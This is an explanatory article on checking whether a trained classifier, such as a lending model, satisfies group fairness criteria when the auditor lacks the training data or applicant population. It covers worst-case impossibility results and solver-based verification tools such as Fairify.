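# Evaluating the group fairness of a trained model without its training data or input distribution

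## Why group fairness depends on the population as well as the model

Group fairness is a family of criteria for judging automated decisions about people. Each criterion compares a statistic, such as the share of applicants who get a loan, across groups that discrimination law protects, such as women and men or people of different races. The decisions usually come from a classifier, a model fitted to past records ("trained") that turns a description of a person into one of a few outputs. The simplest classifiers output either yes, the decision applicants want, or no. The main alternative to group fairness is individual fairness, which means that similar people get similar decisions, as Vidal and Ferry (2026) explain in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*.

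An auditor normally checks a group fairness criterion by running the model on real people's records and counting its decisions. Often no records are available, and the auditor has only the model and a description of its valid inputs. From these, the auditor can in principle work out every decision the model would make, but not how often it would make each one.

### A lender with two thresholds

Suppose a lender's model has two inputs, an applicant's annual income, from 0 to 100 thousand, and their membership of group A or group B. It approves members of A with incomes of at least 40 thousand and members of B with incomes of at least 50 thousand. The *input domain* is the set of all valid inputs to the model, here every income from 0 to 100 thousand combined with either group. Group membership is the *protected attribute*, the characteristic that defines the groups, though in many models it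 isn't an input. A group's *acceptance region* is the set of inputs for which the model approves its members, here incomes from 40 to 100 thousand for A and from 50 to 100 thousand for B. The model's *disagreement set* is the range of incomes where the decision depends on group membership alone, from 40 thousand up to but not including 50 thousand.

So far there are no applicants. The *input distribution*, or population, supplies them: it states how often each input occurs, within each group, among the people who actually apply. Write R_A and R_B for the two acceptance regions, and P_A and P_B for the two groups' income distributions. The *acceptance rate* of group A is P_A(R_A), the share of A's members whose incomes fall inside A's region, and likewise for B. The *demographic parity gap* is the difference:

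gap = P_A(R_A) − P_B(R_B)

Demographic parity holds when the gap is zero. A positive gap favours A and a negative one favours B. Many researchers take the absolute value, which discards the direction. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, keep the sign because they think an audit should identify which group is worse off. They also observe that the gap "depends jointly on the model and the data distribution". This follows from the formula, since the model determines the regions and the population determines the distributions.

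The table below shows how much this matters for three populations. It splits each group's members into those earning under 40, from 40 up to 50, and 50 or more. It also gives the gap for a second, *blind* rule, under which the lender ignores group membership and approves everyone earning 50 or more.

| Population | Group A (%) | Group B (%) | Gap, thresholds 40 and 50 | Gap, one threshold at 50 |
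|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal incomes | 30 / 10 / 60 | 30 / 10 / 60 | +0.10 | 0 |
| B richer | 50 / 10 / 40 | 20 / 10 / 70 | −0.20 | −0.30 |
| A richer | 20 / 10 / 70 | 50 / 10 / 40 | +0.40 | +0.30 |

When both groups have the same income distribution, the lender approves 70% of A (the 10% in the middle band and the 60% above it) and 60% of B. If B is richer, it approves 50% of A and 70% of B, so the gap changes sign. If A is richer, the rates are 80% and 40%. The model is the same in all three cases, and it refuses an applicant from B with an income of 45 thousand but approves an applicant from A with the same income.

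The two gap columns differ by exactly 0.10 in every row because the two-threshold rule accepts everyone the blind rule accepts, plus the members of A who earn between 40 and 50, and they make up 10% of A in each population. The gap under the two-threshold rule therefore has two parts, one from the difference in incomes and one from the difference in thresholds, and the size of each depends on the population. If no member of A earned between 40 and 50, the lower threshold would still be in the model but would add nothing to the gap. For any model that does not give every applicant the same answer, some population produces a gap of −1 or +1.

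### Disparate treatment, disparate impact and proxies

The table separates what discrimination law calls *disparate treatment* and *disparate impact*. Here, disparate treatment means a decision that changes when only the protected attribute changes, and disparate impact means a difference in acceptance rates between groups, whatever its cause. (The legal definitions are fuller, and intent can matter.) The lender's original rule involves disparate treatment in every population, always to B's disadvantage. Its disparate impact is against B in two of the populations and against A in the one where B is richer. The blind rule removes the unequal threshold and so involves no disparate treatment in any population, but where B is richer it widens the gap in acceptance rates from 0.20 to 0.30.

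The blind rule produces a gap because income is a *proxy* in the two unequal populations. A proxy is a feature, other than the protected attribute, that is distributed differently across the groups and so carries information about membership. Suppose the groups are of equal size and A is richer. Then 70 of every 110 applicants with incomes of 50 or more belong to A, so an applicant with a high income has about a 64% chance of belonging to A. If both groups had the same income distribution, the chance would be 50% and income would not be a proxy. Whether a feature is a proxy therefore depends on the population too, so an auditor cannot identify proxies from the list of the model's inputs.

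This is an old problem with the idea that a model is fair if it never receives the protected attribute. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, reject that idea because other features often encode the attribute redundantly. Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in *Fairness Testing*, give a loan example close to the one here. The software in their example considers only income and savings, but it approves a larger fraction of older applicants if older people have more of both, so the difference in approval rates depends on who uses the system.

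Equal acceptance rates can conceal unequal treatment. In another of their cases, the software approves a random 30% of "purple" applicants and the 30% of "green" applicants with the most savings. The gap in acceptance rates is zero, but the two groups face different procedures. Hardt and colleagues add that demographic parity would forbid even a perfect predictor of repayment whenever repayment rates differ between groups. The size of the gap therefore can't by itself prove equal treatment or wrongdoing, though much regulation still calls for measuring it.

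The difference between disparate treatment and disparate impact has recently become more important for American lenders. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, published a rule asserting that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. Lenders should still check for disparate treatment and proxy discrimination, according to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*, and disparate-impact liability survives under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. An audit of the model alone can find disparate treatment, but assessing disparate impact, where lenders are still liable for it, requires information about the population.

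### What happens with the wrong population

An auditor without data from the right population might use a similar population instead. *P2NIA* (Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works on a model that predicts whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars, trained on census-type data from California. The model's demographic parity gap between the sexes was only 0.01 on Californians. When people from each of the other states in the dataset were used instead, the estimate missed the true figure by about 0.13 on average, and six states, including Utah and Nebraska, would have led the auditor to the wrong verdict.

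For that verdict they used a tolerance of 0.2, derived from the "80% rule", a rule of thumb that one group's acceptance rate should be at least 80% of the other's. The conversion is loose because the rule concerns the ratio of the two rates, while the tolerance applies to their difference. Acceptance rates of 50% and 40%, for example, just meet the rule but differ by only 0.10. A stricter tolerance would probably make more of the borrowed states misleading.

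The figures from Utah and Nebraska are wrong only if the model is used on Californians. If a company used the same model in Utah, the Utah figure would be correct and the Californian figure of 0.01 would be wrong. So even if the auditor had the training data, it might not show which figure is correct, because the people in it may differ from the people who now apply.

Collecting more records from the wrong place does not help either, because data from Nebraska does not describe people in California. A larger sample reduces only the error that comes from having too few records. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) measured that error on a model that predicts reoffending among people on parole in Georgia. The true difference in rates between Black and White parolees was −0.07, but more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people, and a quarter of samples of 500, gave a positive difference,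 the wrong direction. An auditor can reduce this error by collecting more records of parolees from Georgia.

### Why error rates need outcomes as well

Some group criteria compare mistakes instead of approvals. The best known is *equalized odds*, which Hardt and colleagues introduced. Let D be the decision (1 for yes), G the group, and Y the true outcome, here 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not. Equalized odds requires

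P(D = 1 | G = A, Y = y) = P(D = 1 | G = B, Y = y), for y = 0 and for y = 1.

In words, the lender must approve the same share of each group's good borrowers and the same share of each group's bad ones. The usual measure of the violation is the larger of the two differences between groups. A weaker version, *equal opportunity*, keeps only the condition on good borrowers.

The model gives D for every possible input, and the population determines how common each input is, but neither contains Y. Y can change both the size and the source of a violation, as the lender with thresholds of 40 and 50 shows when the two groups have equal incomes and 100 people each. Suppose that in both groups exactly those with incomes of 50 or more would repay. The lender then approves all 60 good borrowers in each group. It also approves 10 of A's 40 bad borrowers and none of B's, a violation of 0.25. Now suppose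 instead that everyone with an income of 40 or more would repay. The lender approves all 70 of A's good borrowers but only 60 of B's 70, and no bad borrowers in either group. The violation is now 0.14, and it comes from refusing good borrowers in B rather than approving bad ones in A. The demographic parity gap is 0.10 in both cases, because the decisions and the incomes are the same.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues call access to the true outcomes "a strong assumption". For loans, the outcomes are necessarily incomplete, because a lender can see whether an approved applicant repays, but nobody can see whether a rejected one would have. Measuring demographic parity requires the input distribution, and measuring equalized odds requires the true outcomes as well, so most of what one can establish without data concerns acceptance rates.

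### What the auditor holds

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) lists several forms of access to a system: access to the training data, the training procedure, the model's "skeleton" (its architecture and how its parts connect, without the fitted numbers) and the trained model itself. An auditor with *black-box* access to the trained model can only submit inputs and observe outputs. Access to the weights, the numbers set by training, also lets the auditor inspect how the model computes its answer. Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to examining every component as well.

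They argue that an auditor should have at least black-box access, because only the trained model shows how the deployed system behaves. The same training data can yield many different models, depending on the developer's choices. That argument seems right for questions about what happens to a particular input, but group fairness also depends on the population. The lender's auditor can use queries to find the thresholds of 40 and 50 approximately, and may be able to use the weights to derive them exactly and prove that there are no exceptions elsewhere in the domain. Both methods give the auditor a better account of R_A and R_B, but P_A and P_B remain unknown.

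Zaccour and colleagues describe a Dutch case with the opposite problem, in which the evaluator had data on past decisions but no access to the model. In 2021, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights examined an algorithm that the tax administration used to detect fraud in childcare allowances. The institute could not query the model and had no individual records, but it had tables of the algorithm's correct and incorrect past decisions for each group. These tables served in legal proceedings as evidence of indirect discrimination. Evaluating equalized odds requires only eight counts, which give the number of people in each combination of decision, group and outcome. An evaluator who has these counts does not need the model, but cannot produce them from the model alone.

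The French digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net was closer to that second predicament in 2023. It had the formula behind the family allowance fund's fraud-detection algorithm but could not query the algorithm and had no labelled data, so it rebuilt the model and ran it on simulated profiles of typical claimants. These profiles can show which kinds of claimants the algorithm scores harshly, but estimating how many such claimants exist requires another source of data.

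Newer auditing methods mostly reduce the number of queries or keep the model secret, but they still need a sample from the population. Ajarra and Basu give their auditor a pool of unlabelled inputs sampled from the population. In *Fairness in the Eyes of the Data* (2020), Segal, Adi and colleagues use cryptography to let a regulator certify a model without learning what is in it, but the regulator still needs a sample of people whose groups are known and, for error rates, whose outcomes are also known.

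### Why the data are missing

Commercial secrecy is the most obvious reason auditors lack data. Companies treat their customer records as an asset, and the law often lets them. Cen and Alur note that the risk assessment section of California's consumer privacy act does not "require a business to divulge trade secrets". Zaccour and colleagues find that when organisations have no duty to disclose data, auditors get it mainly on those organisations' terms. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), competition is making AI companies more restrictive about their data and the details of their models.

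Privacy law restricts the data needed to compare groups. The European Union gives special protection to data such as ethnic origin and health. An amendment to its AI Act, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, widened the legal basis for using such data to find and correct bias, but such use remains an exception. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the use must be strictly necessary, synthetic or anonymised data must be inadequate for the purpose, and the provider must delete the sensitive data after correcting the bias. The records that showed the bias may therefore be gone by the time an outside auditor examines the model.

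Developers of "open-weight" models publish the weights for anyone to download but withhold the training code and datasets (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) reports that models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models. Most of these models handle text or images and have little to do with lending, so the figures are not direct evidence about credit models. Still, anyone who downloads an open-weight model has the fullest possible access to its behaviour, but often no data about any person.

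Sometimes the data is missing even though nobody is withholding it. A model that is not yet in use has no applicants to count, and an employer may never have asked candidates for their race or sex. New York City's Local Law 144, which requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, has rules for missing data. Cen and Alur report that auditors must use historical data from actual use, and may use "test data", which can include synthetic inputs, only where the historical records are too few for a statistically significant result. Auditors may not fill the gaps by inferring a candidate's race or sex. They must explain how they obtained the test data, but the rules do not specify how to construct it, and different constructions can give very different results for the same tool.

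## The worst case over every possible population

An auditor who cannot find out who will apply can still work out how large the gap would be if the applicants were as unfavourable as possible. This is the model's *worst-case gap*:

worst-case gap = the largest value of |P_A(R_A) − P_B(R_B)| over all possible P_A and P_B

The model determines the acceptance regions R_A and R_B, and the two groups can have any distributions the input domain allows. A worst-case gap of 0.05 would let an auditor certify a lender's model for every town and every year without seeing any applicant's record, but no model that distinguishes between applicants has a worst-case gap that small.

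### Why the worst-case gap is 1

*Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) proves this as Claim 1. For any domain, any division of it into two non-empty groups, and any *non-constant* classifier, meaning one that approves at least one person and refuses at least one, some distribution makes the demographic parity gap extreme. The claim gives 0.9 as an example of an extreme gap, but the construction in the proof produces a gap of exactly 1.

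The first step of the proof is to find approved people in one group and refused people in the other. If the model approves everyone in A, it must refuse someone in B, because it refuses at least one person overall. The same reasoning works if the model refuses everyone in A, or if everyone in B gets the same answer. If both groups contain approved and refused people, the auditor can pick either combination.

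If half of the population consists of approved people from one group and half consists of refused people from the other, the groups' acceptance rates are 1 and 0. This gap is the maximum, since two shares can't differ by more than 1.

Both of the lending rules from the previous section reach it, in both directions:

| Rule | Income of everyone in A (thousands) | Income of everyone in B (thousands) | Gap |
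|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds 40 and 50 | 45 | 45 | +1 |
| Thresholds 40 and 50 | 30 | 60 | −1 |
| One threshold at 50 | 60 | 45 | +1 |
| One threshold at 50 | 45 | 60 | −1 |

When both groups have identical incomes, the two-threshold rule can still produce a gap of 1, while the blind rule always produces a gap of zero. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) states more generally that if the two groups' data distributions are the same, a model that does not use group membership satisfies every criterion that compares the groups. The worst-case gap does not reveal this difference between the rules, but an auditor can check without population data whether decisions depend on the protected attribute.

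### When group membership is not an input

Claim 1 also covers models that never receive the protected attribute. Lechner and colleagues define the domain as a set of people, each of whom belongs to a group whether or not the model receives that information. The model receives only a *representation*, an encoding of each person's data. The same proof applies as long as the model approves some people and refuses others. The auditor gives everyone in A an input that the model approves and everyone in B one that it refuses, which produces a gap of +1. If members of either group can have either input, swapping the two inputs produces a gap of −1.

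Their target was work on *fair representations*. Researchers hoped that a regulator or data curator could transform a dataset once, for example by removing traces of group membership, and that any classifier built on the result would then be fair. Claim 1 implies that no representation can guarantee demographic parity in every population unless it is so uninformative that it allows only constant classifiers.

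Later papers interpreted this result more narrowly. *Information-Theoretic Bounds on The Removal of Attribute-Specific Bias From Neural Networks* (2023) notes that it rules out a guarantee of fairness on all tasks, but not fairness on a specific task. Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021), in *Fair Representation*, add that the result depends on letting the population shift arbitrarily. For a fixed population, they cite a known bound. If the model does not use group membership, its gap is at most the *total variation distance* between the groups' input distributions. To compute this distance, take the absolute difference between the shares of each group that have a given input, sum these differences over all inputs, and halve the total.

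In the lender example, when group A is richer, the groups' shares differ by 0.30 in the lowest income band, 0 in the middle band and 0.30 in the highest. The distance is half the total, or 0.30, which equals the blind rule's gap. The two-threshold rule can exceed this bound because it uses group membership, and its gap is 0.40. In the populations used to prove Claim 1 for a blind model, the groups have no inputs in common, so the distance is 1 and the bound rules out no possible gap. An auditor needs to know something about the two distributions to get a better bound.

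### The worst case for equalized odds

Claim 2 is the corresponding result for equalized odds, which compares the groups' error rates. Lechner and colleagues fix each person's true outcome, so that only the mix of people can change. Their measure of unfairness is the average of the difference between the groups' false negative rates (the share of good borrowers the lender refuses) and the difference between their false positive rates (the share of bad borrowers it approves). If the true outcomes vary and the classifier is neither constant, nor always right, nor always wrong, then some population makes its unfairness at least 0.5. For example, unfairness is 0.5 if the lender refuses all of one group's good borrowers and none of the other's, and the false positive rates are equal. The scale used earlier takes the larger of the two differences, so this example would be a violation of 1 on that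 scale.

The proof divides people into four kinds: good borrowers approved, good borrowers refused, bad borrowers approved and bad borrowers refused. At least three kinds must exist. With only two, either everyone would have the same outcome, or the model would make the same decision for everyone, always be right, or always be wrong. Any three include both kinds of good borrower or both kinds of bad borrower. The argument is the same in both cases, so we can assume they include both kinds of good borrower.

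If one group contains refused good borrowers and the other contains approved good borrowers, a population made up of only those people has false negative rates of 1 and 0, and an unfairness of 0.5. Otherwise, one group, say A, has no good borrowers. Lechner and colleagues then combine bad borrowers from A with refused good borrowers from B. B's false negative rate is 1, but A's is undefined because it is a share of zero people. They treat such a rate as zero by convention, which gives the difference of 1 required for the proof.

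The claim fails without that convention. In a domain where nobody in A would repay and everybody in B would, good borrowers exist only in B and bad borrowers only in A, so no error rate is defined for both groups in any population. The convention also supplies values for the false positive rates in the easier case, where both are undefined because the constructed population contains no bad borrowers. It matters less there, since the difference in false negative rates doesn't depend on the convention and is a maximal violation of equal opportunity.

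For the lender, the result depends on who would repay. Suppose first that exactly those earning 50 or more would repay. If everyone in the population earns 45, all of them are bad borrowers, and the two-threshold rule approves everyone in A and no one in B. The blind rule makes no mistakes, so Claim 2 does not apply to it and its violation is zero in every population. But if everyone earning 40 or more would repay, the blind rule also fails. When everyone in A earns 45 and everyone in B earns 60, it refuses all the good borrowers in A and none in B.

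### Why the worst case cannot rank models

Suppose the lender tries thresholds of 10 for A and 90 for B, then changes them to 49 and 50, and finally adopts a single threshold of 50. The worst-case gap is 1 at every stage, even though most people would call these changes progress. It is also 1 for a model that approves everyone except members of B who earn exactly 37 thousand. The gap is 0 only if the model approves everybody or refuses everybody.

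This happens because a distribution can put all of a group's members on a single input. The worst-case gap therefore depends on whether certain inputs exist, not on the size of the acceptance regions or the disagreement set. A regulator who limited the worst-case gap to 0.2 would prohibit every model that distinguishes between applicants.

The direction of the gap can be slightly more informative. If a lender approved everyone in A and only some of B, the gap could be anything from 0 to +1, so no population could make the model favour B. Neither of the two lending rules allows that conclusion, because the gap can reach both −1 and +1 under each rule.

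### Whether the bad population is realistic

Lechner and colleagues point out that populations change, in reply to the objection that no lender will ever serve a town where everyone in A earns 60 thousand and everyone in B earns 45 thousand. Applicants to a university programme differ between universities, programmes and academic years, and loan applicants differ by institution, branch, date and the amount they want to borrow. A designer who fixes a representation in advance cannot know which of these populations it will be used on.

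In one of their examples, a training set has 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, while a bank branch has 80 applicants from the first group and 37 from the second. This example is weaker than it looks, because a change in the groups' sizes does not by itself change the demographic parity gap. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026) show this in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, using a model that accepts 80% of one group and 40% of the other. As the second group grows from none of the population to all of it, the overall acceptance rate falls from 80% to 40%, but the gap between the groups stays at 40 percentage points. The branch's gap will differ from the one in the training data only if the people *within* each group are different, for instance if the branch's applicants from one group are unusually poor.

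Such differences do occur between places. *Retiring Adult* (2021) trained models on American census data from individual states to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars, then tested them in other states. The gap between racial groups varied substantially from state to state, and a model adjusted to achieve parity in one state could lose it in another. On the same task, a model trained on nationwide data from 2014 had an essentially constant gap on data from each year up to 2018, though five years of national data might not reveal larger changes at a single bank.

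On nationwide data, the gap between White and Black people was also far from 1, at about 0.18 for a model with no fairness adjustment. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues show that the bias from using the wrong population can grow in proportion to that population's distance from the right one, which suggests that an extreme error requires a very different population. The reply by Lechner and colleagues is a good reason not to assume one fixed population, but it is not evidence that real populations resemble the ones in their proof.

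The worst-case population is also more far-fetched for some models than for others. A lender could easily market a loan to people who earn between 40 and 50 thousand. Under the two-threshold rule, it would approve every such applicant from A and almost none from B, a gap of nearly 1. The blind rule has a gap of 1 only if every applicant from A earns at least 50 thousand and every applicant from B earns less, which is much harder to imagine. The worst case can distinguish these two rules only if the auditor excludes some populations, for instance by considering only those near a reference population, as in *From Fragile to Certified* (2025).

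### A fairness certificate for every input

*Input-agnostic Certified Group Fairness via Gaussian Parameter Smoothing* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) seems to contradict Claim 1. It presents a training method whose fairness guarantee requires no knowledge of the training or deployment distribution. If this guarantee limited the demographic parity gap for every population, Claim 1 would be false.

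The method trains a separate classifier for each group, using only that group's data, and penalises differences between the classifiers' parameters, or weights. It then averages the parameters to get one overall model for everybody. Each classifier is also *smoothed*: its output is the average over many random changes to its parameters, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Smoothing limits how much the output can change when the parameters change. With K groups, and d as the largest distance between any two groups' parameters, Jin and colleagues prove that for every input x from group k,

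|overall model's output at x − group k's own classifier's output at x| ≤ (K − 1)d / (√(2π) K σ)

The certificate is called input-agnostic because the right-hand side of the inequality does not contain x. It does contain d and σ, so the certificate holds the trained parameters fixed while the inputs vary. Fairness here means that the shared model should treat each group almost as well as a model made specially for that group. The inequality compares two models on the same person, not the acceptance rates of two groups.

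A perfect certificate is compatible with very different approval rates for the two groups. Suppose the separate classifiers for A and B are identical, each approving people who earn about 50 or more. Then d is zero and the certificate is perfect. But if everyone in A earns 90 and everyone in B earns 10, the overall model still approves nearly all of A and nearly none of B.

The paper's own measurements also show that the certificate is not an upper limit on the parity gap. The certificate was 0.0147 on Adult, a census dataset for predicting income, and 0.0114 on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. The measured parity gaps between the sexes were several times larger, at 0.05 and 0.11. Jin and colleagues also report stable results across five parts of the Adult test data, which they describe as having quite different distributions. However, they drew those parts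 at random from the same data, so the differences are mostly sampling noise and the experiment is a weak test of a change in population. An outside auditor would also have difficulty computing the certificate, because it requires the separate classifiers as well as the finished model.

### Two meanings of "distribution-free"

Statisticians often call a guarantee "distribution-free", which sounds like exactly what an auditor without data needs. They mean that the guarantee makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. It still requires a sample from that distribution. For an estimate of the gap from n people, a typical guarantee has this form:

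for every population P, if the n people come from P, the estimate is within ε of the gap under P, with probability at least 1 − δ

The estimate changes with P because the sample does. A worst-case gap is a single number that must hold for every P without using a sample, and Claim 1 implies that this number is useless.

In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) give statistical guarantees. A company plans to replace its model, and the auditor looks for a replacement with the same demographic parity gap. The auditor receives people drawn independently from the population, together with the current model's decisions about them. For a finite list of candidate models, the sample size they derive is of the order of (18/ε²) × log(8 × number of candidates/δ). With 1,000 candidates, an error of 0.05 (ε) and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), this is roughly 86,000 people. For infinite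 families of models, they also prove a lower limit on the sample size, so the need for data is not specific to their algorithm.

*FaiREE* (Li, Zou and Zhang, 2022), a method for adjusting a trained model's thresholds, needs far fewer people but also their outcomes. It guarantees with probability 1 − δ that the difference between two groups' true positive rates (the share of good borrowers approved) stays below a tolerance α. Each group must include at least log(δ/2)/log(1 − α) people with a good outcome, rounded up. For a tolerance of 0.05 and 95% confidence, that is 72 good borrowers from each group. If they all come from California, the guarantee covers only California, and the lender needs a new sample before relying on it in Nebraska.

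### The No-Free-Fairness theorems

Some other recent impossibility results have names that suggest they apply to every model. *No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) proves three theorems about the ratio between two groups' average harm, where harm can be any non-negative measure, such as the rate of wrong decisions. Theorem 2 shows that for any algorithm learning from a finite sample, there is a task where a perfect rule exists but the expected ratio is at least 1/4. (The ratio has a minimum denominator, to avoid dividing by zero.) Because this theorem is only about learning algorithms, it doesn't bound the ratio for a finished model, which is what an auditor has. The bound is also weaker than the theorem's name suggests, since two groups with equal harm have a ratio of 1, which satisfies it.

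Theorems 1 and 3 apply to a fixed model, but under one given distribution. Theorem 1 assumes that even the best possible rule has some unavoidable loss in one group. If the best rule would be wrong about 10% of B, then any model with equal error rates in A and B must be wrong about at least 10% of people overall. The same argument gives Theorem 3, where the unavoidable loss comes from a limited family of models, such as one too simple to describe B well. To use either result, the auditor must know the size of this loss, which depends on the population and its true outcomes.

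For acceptance rates, Theorem 1 gives no bound even when the auditor knows the population. Than expresses demographic parity by assigning a loss of 1 to every approval and 0 to every refusal. A rule that refuses everybody then has zero loss in both groups, so the lowest possible loss is zero, which violates the theorem's assumption. Theorem 3 does not apply, for the same reason, whenever the family of models includes that rule.

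## What can be proved for every population

The blind lending rule and the two-threshold rule have the same worst-case gap of 1, but only the two-threshold rule can give different answers to two applicants with the same income. For the blind rule, an auditor can prove from the model alone that no such pair exists. The proof covers every valid input, however common or rare, so it holds wherever the lender does business.

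### The disagreement set and the gap

Let x stand for everything the model receives about an applicant except group membership, M(x, A) for its decision if the applicant belongs to A, and M(x, B) for its decision if the same applicant belongs to B. The disagreement set, written Δ, is then

Δ = all x for which M(x, A) ≠ M(x, B)

It consists of the inputs that lie in only one group's acceptance region. For the two-threshold rule, these are incomes from 40 up to 50 thousand. The blind rule has no such inputs.

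Suppose both groups have the same distribution of the other features, Q. Inputs that lie in both acceptance regions add equally to the two acceptance rates and cancel, which leaves

gap = Q(inputs accepted only for A) − Q(inputs accepted only for B)

Together these two kinds of input make up Δ, so

|gap| ≤ Q(Δ)

In the equal-incomes population, 10% of each group earn between 40 and 50, and the gap is 0.10. The gap equals the bound here because every disagreement favours A, but it can also be much smaller. If another 10% of each group earned between 80 and 90, and the lender approved those in B but refused those in A, the disagreements would cancel. The gap would then be zero, although 20% of applicants would get a different answer if they belonged to the other group.

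If Δ is empty, the bound implies that the gap is zero for every Q. If Δ contains even one x, the gap is 1 or −1 in a population where everyone has that x.

When the groups have different distributions, adding and subtracting P_A(R_B) splits the gap in two:

gap = [P_A(R_A) − P_A(R_B)] + [P_A(R_B) − P_B(R_B)]

The first bracket is the effect on A of having its own rule instead of B's, and its size cannot exceed P_A(Δ). The second is the gap that would remain if the lender applied B's rule to everyone, and it comes entirely from proxies. For the two-threshold rule in the population where A is richer, the brackets are 0.10 and 0.30.

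When Δ is empty, the first bracket is zero, but the second is unchanged. This is why the blind rule passes the test but still has gaps of 0.30 in the two unequal populations. The proof rules out disparate treatment in every population, but it limits disparate impact only where the groups are alike.

Researchers who verify this property usually call it individual fairness. They normally count two people as similar only if they match in everything except the protected attribute, so the property is narrower than "similar decisions for similar people."

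### Asking a solver for a counterexample

Finding Δ for the lender takes one look at the two thresholds. A neural network might have a dozen or more input features and no visible thresholds, and its valid inputs are far too numerous to try one by one. Biswas and Rajan (2022), in *Fairify*, instead gave the problem to an SMT solver, a program that takes a set of logical and arithmetic conditions and either finds values that satisfy them all or proves that none exist. Their query contains two copies of the network, one for each of two imaginary applicants, and asks for inputs such that:

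- every feature of both applicants is within its valid range;
- the applicants have the same value for every unprotected feature;
- they have different values for the protected attribute;
- one copy's output is on the "yes" side of the threshold and the other's is on the "no" side.

For the two-threshold rule, a solver could return two inputs with an income of 45, one in group A and one in group B. For the blind rule, it would report that the conditions have no solution, which proves that Δ is empty. If the solver runs out of time, we don't know whether Δ is empty.

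The auditor needs the network's weights and the range of each feature, but no records of people. Biswas and Rajan took the ranges from training data for convenience, but the auditor could get them from an application form instead.

The main obstacle is the solver's running time. The networks in these studies consist of layers of *neurons*, each computing a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and outputting that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The solver may have to consider both cases for every neuron, so there are up to 2ⁿ combinations for n neurons, or about 35 trillion for 45 neurons. Vidal and Ferry list fairness auditing among the problems that are NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on every instance. The problem is also harder than the one many network verification tools solve, because those tools check whether small changes to one given input alter the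 decision, while here both applicants can be anywhere in the domain.

### How Fairify works

Fairify makes the query manageable by dividing the domain and shrinking the network. It cuts the range of each large feature into pieces and treats each combination of pieces as a separate region. With the settings Biswas and Rajan used, this gave 201 regions for German Credit (a dataset about credit risk), 510 for Bank Marketing (about which clients take up a deposit account), and 16,000 for the Adult census data. A counterexample in one region shows that Δ is not empty, but proving that Δ is empty requires ruling out counterexamples in every region.

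Within a small region, many neurons never switch on. Fairify finds them by computing the largest value each weighted sum can take. Suppose a neuron computes 2a − 3b − 5, where a is between 0 and 2 and b is between 1 and 4. The largest possible value is 4 − 3 − 5 = −4, so the neuron always outputs zero and Fairify can delete it without changing any decision in that region. If this arithmetic can't show whether a neuron is always off, Fairify runs a small solver query on that neuron alone. In one region of a census network, the pruning removed 86% of the neurons, and the solver then found a counterexample in about 21 seconds.

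If the solver has no answer after 100 seconds, Fairify deletes more neurons, this time without proof. It runs the network on 1,000 random valid inputs and removes neurons that never switched on and whose values look small. The result then applies to the reduced network, which Biswas and Rajan suggest the developer could deploy instead of the original. An outside auditor has to judge the model already in use, so a certificate that depends on this step is of little help. A counterexample is still useful, because the auditor can run the original model on both inputs and check whether its answers differ.

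The evaluation of Fairify covered 25 networks with between 10 and 318 neurons, 16 of them from Kaggle, a site for sharing data and models. Without pruning, the solver settled only one network in 30 hours. Fairify settled 19 of the 25 within 30 minutes each, and three more when given an hour and smaller regions. All 22 had counterexamples, and Fairify did not certify any network as a whole.

The results by region are more varied, as these five networks from the 30-minute runs show:

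| Network (dataset) | Neurons | Regions | With a counterexample | Proved free of them | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GC4 (German Credit) | 24 | 201 | 2 | 199 | 0 |
| GC3 (German Credit) | 23 | 201 | 195 | 6 | 0 |
| BM6 (Bank Marketing) | 35 | 510 | 156 | 354 | 0 |
| AC9 (Adult) | 12 | 16,000 | 399 | 342 | 15,259 |
| AC7 (Adult) | 145 | 16,000 | 0 | 7 | 15,993 |

GC3 and GC4 both fail the test, although one has counterexamples almost everywhere and the other in only two regions. The number of regions with counterexamples is only a rough guide to the size of Δ, since a region counts the same whether it contains one disagreement or millions. Auditors can measure the size of Δ by sampling, counting or computing volumes.

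*FairQuant* (2024) replaces the solver with symbolic intervals, which are bounds on each neuron's value expressed in terms of the inputs. It divides the domain only where these bounds are too loose to give an answer, instead of fixing all the regions at the start.

### How far one person's score can move

A counterexample shows that the protected attribute matters for somebody, but not how much. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) measures how much it matters with a number, k. The method keeps a person's other features fixed, runs the network on different values of the protected attributes, sorts the scores into bands 0.05 wide, and counts the bands that contain a score. If k is 1, the protected attributes make no noticeable difference, and the highest possible value is 20.

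Their tool, HyFair, also uses two copies of the network, but writes them as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear conditions in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each neuron, a variable that can only be 0 or 1 records whether the neuron is on. The solver looks for the pair of inputs whose scores differ most, and HyFair then starts a random search from that pair for people with a higher k.

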